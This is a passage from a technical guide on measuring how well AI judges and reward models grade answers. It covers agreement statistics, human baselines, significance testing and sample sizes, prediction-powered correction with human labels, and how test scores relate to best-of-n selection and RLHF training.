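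*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports a similar difference. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Agreement may fall this much because judges rarely declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons.

JudgeBench and RewardBench have only two possible labels, and Norman and colleagues report average gaps between accuracy and kappa of 24 points on the first and 10 on the second. When two labels are equally common, kappa is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy, so the gap equals the error rate, 1 − a. The judges' average error rates on the two tests are 21% and 9%, close to the reported gaps. Correcting for chance on such tests therefore does little more than rescale accuracy.

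A kappa of 0.51 is also better than it looks, because human experts agree with each other about as often. In the 2023 study, two experts agreed on 63% of comparisons in the first turn of a conversation and 67% in the second, including ties. With a chance level of one third, these are kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. The kappas of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges range from 0.38 to 0.51, so the best of them match the experts' level of agreement.

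The judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that their order there means little. Only three points of kappa separate 5th place from 15th, while the same judges span 60 points on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The labels also differ, so a judge can agree with the experts' preferences on MT-Bench and still miss the objective errors that JudgeBench tests for. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three tests.

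A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because a judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same MT-Bench comparisons, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time, with an alpha of 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges in that experiment. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one of the two positions in about 69% of its verdicts.

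### Comparing the judge with a held-out human

An agreement score means little unless we know what a person would score on the same items. Researchers often make this comparison in a way that favours the judge. They measure how often the judge agrees with a pooled label, such as the majority verdict or median score of several people, and compare that with how often individual people agree with one another.

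Suppose each person answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and people's mistakes are independent. Two people will agree on 68% of items. The majority of five people will be right 94% of the time, because pooling cancels many individual mistakes. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will therefore agree with this majority on 77% of items. Compared with the 68% agreement between two people, the judge seems more than eight points better than a person, although it is exactly as accurate. The fair comparison is with a sixth person, outside the panel, who would also agree with the majority on 77% of items.

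He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this correction to judges of software engineering work. They reanalysed three datasets:

- 1,163 summaries of code, with three ratings each
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to code, with six ratings each
- 124 code samples, which nine students rated for readability

For each dataset, three gaps in alpha were calculated for the judge that had done best in the original study. A positive gap means that alpha is higher for people than for the judge.

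- **Raw gap:** agreement among people, minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label
- **Matched gap:** a held-out person's agreement with the pooled label of the others, minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label
- **Pairwise gap:** average agreement between two people, minus average agreement between the judge and one person

| Judge and task | Items | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
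|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, readability | all 124 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4, how well a commit message explains the reason for a change | all 400 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| The same | 200 contested | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4-turbo, content of Python summaries | all 569 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| The same | 68 contested | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.28 |

Mistral Large and GPT-4 both beat people on the raw gap over all items, but fall behind when judges and people make the same kind of comparison. He et al. compared judges with people on nine combinations of dataset, criterion and programming language. People led on the matched and pairwise gaps in all nine, by 0.03 to 0.31, although their lead on readability was within the margin of error.

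### Why judges seem to win on contested items

The judges look best on items where people's ratings differ widely. For commit messages, most of GPT-4's lead comes from pooling. The lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 when measured against a held-out person, and the remaining 0.06 could be chance. But the pairwise lead of 0.07 is statistically significant, so GPT-4 may have a slight edge on these messages.

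For the Python summaries, holding out a person makes no difference because of how He and colleagues selected the items. They counted a summary as contested when these same raters gave it different scores, so the raters' agreement on it has to be low. The judge's scores played no part in the selection, so they aren't constrained in this way.

He and colleagues measured this effect by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and calling a summary contested if the other two disagreed. This rater "beat" the other two by 0.39 on Python summaries and 0.48 on Java summaries. GPT-4-turbo, compared with the same two raters on the same summaries, led by only 0.30 and 0.26. By this measure, an ordinary rater would have looked superhuman, and by a wider margin than the AI judge.

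Having six raters allows a more direct control. He and colleagues split the commit-message raters into two groups of three, then used one group to find the contested messages and the other to score GPT-4. They repeated this for all 20 possible splits, and GPT-4's average lead over a held-out person fell to 0.03.

Selecting items by human agreement also makes judges look worse on the clearest items. If a researcher selects the items that everyone scored the same, human agreement on them is perfect by construction, and any deviation by the judge counts as a shortfall. When He and colleagues selected items without using the held-out person's ratings, human agreement on the clearest commit messages dropped from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing what changed and to 0.76 for explaining why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people, but Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest readability samples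 fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

Newer judges did not do consistently better. He et al. tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine the ratings of several AI agents. Each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original study's best judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. This may be partly because the three newer models used prompts written for older ones. CodeVisionary, one of the multi-agent systems, did beat the held-out person on readability, by 0.16 in the stricter check.

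For ranking several judges, He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA):

HCA = Σ w (R − J) / Σ w (R − C)

For each item, C is the average distance between two people's ratings, J is the average distance between the judge's rating and people's ratings, and R is the distance expected from a judge that draws scores at random from all the human ratings. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative, so items on which people agree count most. A random judge scores about 0, and a judge that is as close to people as people are to one another scores 1. On explaining the reason for a change, GPT-4 scores 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.76. On describing the change itself, Opus scores 0.79 and GPT-4 scores 0.75, but their margins of error overlap.

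A judge can score above 1 just by giving ratings near the middle of a human panel's, so a score above 1 does not show that it is better than people. If three people rate an item 4, 4 and 3, their ratings differ from each other by two thirds of a point on average. A judge that answers 4 differs from them by only a third of a point on average.

A human baseline can also overstate how well people do. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 graders could predict which of two pieces of code a programmer had preferred. On a set of 30 examples, the majority of human annotators matched the programmer's choice 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of task, which was 12 to 23 points better than the best grader. But this compares the pooled judgement of several people with that of a single grader, and one annotator would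 probably have done worse than the majority. The graders' overall accuracy also seems to count verdicts that change with the order of the answers as errors. Without those verdicts, the best grader for chat-based coding was right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for people, and 30 examples are far too few to tell which is better.

### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

A team that wants to hand annotation over to a judge needs a yes or a no, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for this decision:

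1. Hold out one human annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the judge or the held-out annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A draw counts as a success for both.
3. Compare the judge's success rate with the annotator's, after subtracting an allowance from the annotator's rate. Calderon and colleagues use 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Repeat for every annotator. The judge passes if it comes out significantly ahead of at least half of them.

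The test needs at least three annotators and often only 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried it on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. With no worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of MT-Bench items but did not outperform any of the three experts. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval.

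To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's success rate over all annotators. This average usually ranks judges much as accuracy does, but not on SummEval. There, Mistral 7B had the highest average, 0.62, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. GPT-4o had a lower average, 0.48, but a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels. If most summaries deserve a similar score, a judge that gives nearly all of them that score will often be as close to the panel as a person is. By this measure, it can therefore be an acceptable substitute for a person even if it doesn't separate good summaries from bad ones.

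The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one human rating per item with the judge's and compares the panel's alpha before and after. With panels of three, the judge passes if the data rule out a rise of more than 10% in the panel's disagreement, 1 − α. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each judge used its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of up to five attempts. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2. If people barely agree, a judge has little agreement to reduce, and in simulations even random ratings began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

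In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) test whether a judge's pattern of agreement distinguishes it from human raters. 54 models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three people also scored each answer. A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers then calculate its average kappa with the three people and compare that with the kappas among the people. The judge counts as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average.

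Thirty-six judges passed the first step. Of these, 23 were human-like, four agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, and nine failed the second step. Those nine might just be too harsh or too lenient, which a user could correct, so their failure does not show that they discriminate poorly.

The cut-off is also unstable, because it depends on the spread among only three people and differs between judges. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, although Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753. The four judges with unusually high agreement had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, barely above the 0.801 that Han and colleagues report for people. Han and colleagues don't determine whether such judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

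### When people are the weaker standard

If a judge is more accurate than the people who check it, some of its disagreements with them come from their mistakes. Suppose people label 80% of yes/no items correctly. One judge is right on 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees with them on 74% of items. Another judge is right on only 80%, but half of its mistakes fall on items that people also get wrong. It agrees with them on 80% of items, so ranking the two by agreement would put the worse judge first.

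Omar and colleagues could check for this on CIFAR-10H, because its images have correct labels as well as human ones. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least that accurate passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring for simple images, which people label well, but it is weaker evidence about long proofs or specialist questions, where people make more mistakes and a judge may share them.

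In the 2023 MT-Bench study, researchers showed participants GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. Participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of them had probably made a mistake, but people can also abandon a correct answer after reading a fluent explanation. Adding a second AI judge may not show who was right, because AI judges often agree with one another more than with people. On Chatbot Arena pairs without ties, GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other 95% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with human voters 87% of the time and Claude 84%.

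A better check is to compare a sample of the disagreements between the judge and the original raters against a more reliable authority, such as a program, a known answer, or a specialist who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge. Some disagreements can't be settled because more than one rating is defensible. But if the specialist usually agrees with the judge, training the judge to agree more with the original raters would make it worse.

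## How many labelled items does it take to tell two graders apart?

When two equally good graders are tested on a few hundred items, one will usually score higher by luck. The likely size of that lead depends on the number of items and how often the graders disagree. Comparing both graders item by item on the same items can often detect a real difference with fewer than half the items needed when each grader gets a different set.

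### Testing the difference item by item

Suppose graders S and T each pick a winner in the same 500 answer pairs.

| | T right | T wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S right | 380 | 40 |
| S wrong | 22 | 58 |

S is right on 84.0% of the pairs and T on 80.4%, a lead of 3.6 points. The 438 pairs on which both are right or both are wrong give no hint of which grader is better, so the evidence lies in the other 62. If the graders were equally accurate, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from half and half:

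χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / 62 = 5.2,

where b and c are the numbers of items on which only S or only T is right. Equally accurate graders would produce a value this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). An analyst who treats 84.0% and 80.4% as results from two unrelated samples gets p ≈ 0.14 and would probably put the lead down to luck. That calculation ignores the fact that both graders faced the same hard items. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 0.5 to 6.7 points. Without it, the interval runs from −1.1 to 8.3.

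Pairing can also reduce the number of labels needed. When there are only two possible verdicts, graders that agree are either both right or both wrong, whatever the label is. So a tester could run both graders on all 500 pairs and have people label only the 62 disputed ones. Those labels would give the difference in accuracy, 18/500, but not either grader's own accuracy. For example, in the RewardBench recheck by Li and colleagues, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17 disputed pairs out of a sample of 400, and with JEV on 5. An exact coin-toss calculation gives p ≈ 0.02 for that split, so the three-point lead is probably real, although it rests on only 22 decided pairs.

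### How many items a given gap requires

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of items needed is about

n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of items on which exactly one grader is right. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. For S and T, d is 0.124 and δ is 0.036, which gives about 740 pairs. Roughly 92 of those would be disputed and need a label.

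If the true gap is 3.6 points, a test with 500 pairs detects it only about 63% of the time, so the tester in the example was a little lucky to detect it. Significant results from tests with too few pairs tend to exaggerate the gap, because only the larger observed gaps reach significance.

| True gap | Exactly one right on 5% of items | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
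| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Halving the gap between two graders roughly quadruples the number of labelled items needed to tell them apart. Two versions of one judge usually agree, so comparing them takes fewer items than comparing two unrelated judges with the same gap.

Many published leads are too small for the tests behind them. If exactly one of two judges is right on 10% of 350 JudgeBench pairs, the test can reliably detect only a gap of about 4.7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 0.8 points over Claude Opus 4.6 would take nearly 1,000 pairs to confirm, even if Gemini were right everywhere that Opus was. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried several ways of prompting five judges on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs, and estimated that the smallest detectable difference was 4 to 5 points. The headline finding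 is that a cheap judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can outperform more expensive ones. But Flash scored 71.0% and Claude Sonnet 4, with the same prompting method, scored 69.5%, which is too close to rank them on 400 pairs. (At about a fifteenth of the price, Flash may still be the better buy.)

Kotawala (2026) tested such calculations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. In simulations with 500 items, five paired tests all had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. Where the formula predicted 80% power, McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap (described below) typically had 79%. Two more conservative versions of McNemar's test, an exact one and one with a standard correction for small counts, typically had 76%. In three real comparisons of language models, samples of the size given by the formula detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time.

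Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala also found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. For S and T, the unpaired formula requires about 1,770 items per grader, 2.4 times as many as the paired formula.

Some calculators make it easy to underestimate how many items a paired test needs. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between the two graders' results, the test needs 1,028 items. Multiplying the unpaired answer from G*Power or R's pwr package, two popular tools, by one minus the correlation gives only 515, because those tools use the variance of one grader's results, while a difference involves the variance of both.

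### Scores, AUC and small samples

McNemar's test needs every result to be right or wrong. The paired bootstrap also works for graded scores, ties counted as half, and summary measures such as J or kappa:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping both graders' results for each item together.
2. Calculate the difference between the graders on this new sample.
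3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items because they are usually too narrow. When Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 items from a larger test of eight prompts, the standard bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. For small sets of right-or-wrong results, Arawjo recommends an interval developed by Bonett and Price, which is wider but more reliable.

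For two AUCs measured on the same items, the usual choice is DeLong's test. For each good item, it takes the share of bad items that a grader scores lower. For each bad item, it takes the share of good items that the grader scores higher. The average of either set of shares is the grader's AUC. The test then subtracts one grader's share from the other's, item by item. If u stands for these differences on the m good items and v for those on the k bad items, then

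z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(Var(u)/m + Var(v)/k).

A z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the method assumes that both models were fixed before the test and that the test items are an independent random sample.

A team that trains its own graders can easily break these assumptions by using cross-validation, which scores each part of the data with a model trained on the rest. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that were equally good by design. DeLong's test gave a false positive in 21% of cases after one round of ten-part cross-validation, and in 77% after 30 rounds. Using a separate test set avoids the problem.

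The bootstrap can replace DeLong's test when only part of the ROC curve matters, such as the low false-alarm rates that are important for best-of-n selection. The software package *pROC* runs this bootstrap test with 2,000 resamples by default.

A significance test cannot make up for a measure that ignores how often a judge wrongly flags correct items. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted one faulty step in each of 450 chains of mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the faulty steps and OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 92.0%, a difference that was not significant under McNemar's test (p = 0.09). But DeepSeek also flagged 29.6% of the original, correct steps, while o4-mini flagged only 10.4%. Their J values are therefore 0.65 and 0.82, and o4-mini is clearly the better discriminator.

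### Items that share a prompt

All these calculations treat items as independent, but many tests draw several items from one prompt. RM-Bench makes nine pairs from each, and a grader that misunderstands the prompt may get most of them wrong. If each prompt supplies m items, the required number of items grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where ICC is the correlation, within a prompt, of the item-by-item differences between the graders. With nine pairs per prompt and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 3.4. RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs would then carry as much information as about 3,500 independent ones. The remedy is to bootstrap whole prompts, each with all its items, instead of single items.

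When groups are large, even a tiny correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Kotawala compared adjacently ranked models among the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, and about 430 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from certain subjects. Accounting for this raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the test contains, even though the ICC was only 0.036. The higher figure applies to claims about subjects in general and is too pessimistic for claims about only the 14 in the test.

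### Comparing many graders

Ten graders form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction makes such false alarms rare by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it requires more items. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons require 2.1 times as many. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

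In Soumik's results, five of 20 comparisons between a prompting method and a judge's plain prompt were significant on their own, but only three remained significant under this method. The third smallest p-value, 0.0009, was below its limit of 0.05/18, or 0.0028, while the fourth, 0.004, was above its limit of 0.0029. The three significant results were gains of 7.3 to 11.5 points, and the other two were gains of less than five.

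Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, combined several of these precautions. They compared JEV with three AI judges on nine sets of human-labelled items, for 27 comparisons in total. They bootstrapped whole submissions because each submission had several criteria to grade. JEV differed significantly from the other judge in eight comparisons, leading in four and trailing in four. Resampling by shared prompt or context also gave eight significant differences, but only four remained significant after Holm's correction.

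Of the other 19 comparisons, eight showed that the two judges were equivalent and 11 were inconclusive. Rao and Callison-Burch counted two judges as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within five points of zero. A buyer hoping to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one needs evidence of equivalence, because almost any two graders will show no significant difference if the test is small enough.

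### Correcting many judge scores with a few human labels

A judge can score thousands of answers in the time that people take to label a hundred, but more items do not cancel a judge's systematic errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the related point that disagreement between judges adds an error to benchmark scores that no number of items can reduce. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's average error, then removes it from the judge's scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the basic estimate of an AI system's true pass rate as

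(average judge score on the unlabelled answers) + (average of human score minus judge score on the labelled answers).

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 100 more, picked at random, the judge passes 68 and people pass 60. The judge's pass rate is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate of the human pass rate is 62%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge errs. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little influence on the estimate.

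The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With n labelled items out of N that the judge has scored, the labels are worth as much as

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels used without a judge. Arawjo tested this in simulations for evalstats, a free Python package that applies PPI to common statistical tests. With 1,000 scored items, the judge made each label worth about 1.5 labels at ρ² = 0.4 and about 2.3 at ρ² = 0.6. At ρ² = 0.2 the gain could be as small as 6%, and Arawjo advises against using judges below that level.

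For yes/no verdicts, ρ follows from the judge's discrimination and threshold:

ρ = J × √(π(1 − π) / (m(1 − m))),

where π is the share of answers that are wrong and m is the share that the judge passes. Take graders A and B from the opening section, with half of the answers wrong. Lenient A, with a J of 0.45, has a ρ² of 0.25, and B, with a J of 0.60, has a ρ² of 0.36. With plenty of unlabelled answers, 100 human labels do the work of 134 when A assists and 156 when B does.

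PPI can also help test a grader. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives corrected estimates of the hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC. To measure a cheaper grader, a team could have a strong model provisionally label thousands of items, have people label a random few hundred of them, and use both sets of labels.

A judge can still need correction when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies in which two conditions were equal but the judge favoured one of them. On rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because when a judge has little random noise, even a small constant bias looks like a real effect. In another simulated example, a judge that favoured long answers had an agreement of 0.83 with human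 ratings. It found no difference between two prompts for drafting feedback on practice job interviews, although the prompt that produced shorter feedback was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. Correcting the judge with 15 labelled items per prompt gave an estimate of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

Arawjo treats 15 labels per condition as the minimum and recommends at least 30. People must label a random sample, not the items that look interesting. The sample must also not be used to tune the judge's prompt, or the judge will look more accurate on it than it is on other items.

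### The limit for a judge no better than the system it evaluates

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the AI system it evaluates, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem assumes that:

- human labels and judge verdicts are both yes or no;
- the labelled and unlabelled items are independent random samples from the same source;
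- the method is unbiased and doesn't model how verdicts depend on the content of each prompt;
- the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.

Under the first three assumptions, no method can make one label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Under the last assumption, ρ² is at most 0.5, so this limit is at most 2.

An example shows why such a judge helps so little. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. At worst, the judge passes every answer, which still agrees with the labels 90% of the time but saves no labels.

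The limit rises as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. A similar limit holds for PPI when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes or no. In Dorner and colleagues' 2024 experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, yes/no verdicts more than halved the number of labels needed only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts never did. Judges have improved greatly since then, but so have the systems they evaluate. The newest systems are still the hardest to judge, unless checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

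A judge's scores can also guide the choice of items to label, which the theorem does not cover. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten bins by judge score and sampled each bin in proportion to its size. They then averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. In their main comparisons, adding the best fixed PPI-style correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores. Sampling some bins more heavily reduced the error in some datasets but increased it in others, because the judge there was confident about answers on which human ratings varied.

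A team can also plan how many human and AI ratings to collect before it starts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates the numbers needed for a chosen statistical power when the judge rates every item and people rate a sample. Its method assigns more of the human ratings to the kinds of item on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

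## Does the grader with the higher test score select and train better?

A higher test score is a fair guide to how well a grader picks one answer out of several, if the test measures how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. The score predicts training results much less reliably. Training with graders that had nearly equal scores has improved one model and made another worse.

### Why a decent correlation can hide poor selection

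*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested best-of-n selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

Across all the answers, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The reason becomes clear if we split each score into a prompt effect and an answer effect:

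score of answer i to prompt x = (average score for prompt x) + (answer i's deviation from that average)

The reference scores split in the same way. Prompt averages account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, because some prompts get poor answers from every model. The overall correlation is then a weighted sum:

r_overall = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

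With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt.

Landesberg therefore measures selection directly, by the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

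Each quality is an average over prompts. On a scale where random picking scores 0% and perfect picking scores 100%, GPT-5 scored 21.0%. It found the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Ties caused much of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks one at random, and the expected quality is 0.74 instead of 0.90. The judge then recovers none of the possible gain over a random pick. A judge that could rule out only the worst answer would recover 13% of that gain, and one that narrowed the choice to the best two would recover 37%.

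The same four answers show that pairwise accuracy can also mislead. A judge that swaps only the top two answers gets five of the six pairs right, but it always picks the 0.70 answer, which is worse than picking at random, so its recovery is −27%. A judge that puts the 0.90 answer first and reverses the other three gets only three pairs right, yet it recovers 100%.

### Comparing judges on recovery

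Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. Five judges are too few to choose between the measures on that basis. But the table suggests that the overall correlation is more misleading about how much a judge will help than about which judge is better, at least when all the judges score the same answers.

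Easy items inflate these measures, as they do J and d', so you can't compare results from different sets of answers. Including a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at ranking the four ordinary answers.

The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations also depends on how much the labels differ between prompts. A program marked 32 answers to each of 512 mathematics prompts as right or wrong, and only 30% of the variance in these labels was between prompts. On this set, the judge's overall correlation was 0.38, its within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and it recovered 30% of the gain.

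Recalibrating the scores does not improve selection. Landesberg adjusted all five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better without changing their order. Overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed because each judge still ranked the answers to a prompt as before.

### Do direct comparisons fix the ties?

In another test, Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers at a time and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, switching from separate scores to direct comparisons cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 nearly always chose one answer, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

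The 61.2% is comparable with the 21.1% from the same pairs, but not with the 21.0% from the four-answer test. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and the random baseline and possible gain are different. In addition, 500 of the 7,000 pairs contrasted an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one. GPT-5 got almost all of these right, and they count disproportionately because recovery adds up quality and the gaps in these pairs are large. Separate scores recovered about 21% in both tests by coincidence.

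The improvement also did not carry over when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% of the gain with comparisons and 26.2% with single scores, on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8%, on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, by 51.3% to 20.7%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. Since GPT-5's recovery from single scores ranged from 21% to 80% across these tests, none of the figures will transfer reliably to another product. A team should measure recovery with its own prompts, its own generator and the number of answers it plans to sample.

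When a grader picks from n answers, a larger n makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but also that at least one is wrong in a way the grader overrates. Frick and colleagues plotted the quality of each grader's pick as n grew to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models' picks got worse as n increased.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Training depends on the gaps between a grader's scores as well as their order. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, generates several answers to a prompt. The grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. If the scores are almost equal, the policy hardly changes, even if the grader ranked the answers correctly.

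*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy produces. Suppose the policy gives three answers equally often, each better than the last. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. It orders every pair correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, but its reward variance is 0.087, about 1,300 times as large.

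Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result holds for any measure of improvement, including true quality, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

The researchers first put all reward models on a common scale, because multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. The remaining differences in variance depend on which answers each reward model separates. A reward model may score good answers far above terrible ones but give nearly the same score to all the answers a particular policy produces. That policy would then learn slowly from it, though a weaker one might learn well. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the most effective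 reward model differed from policy to policy.

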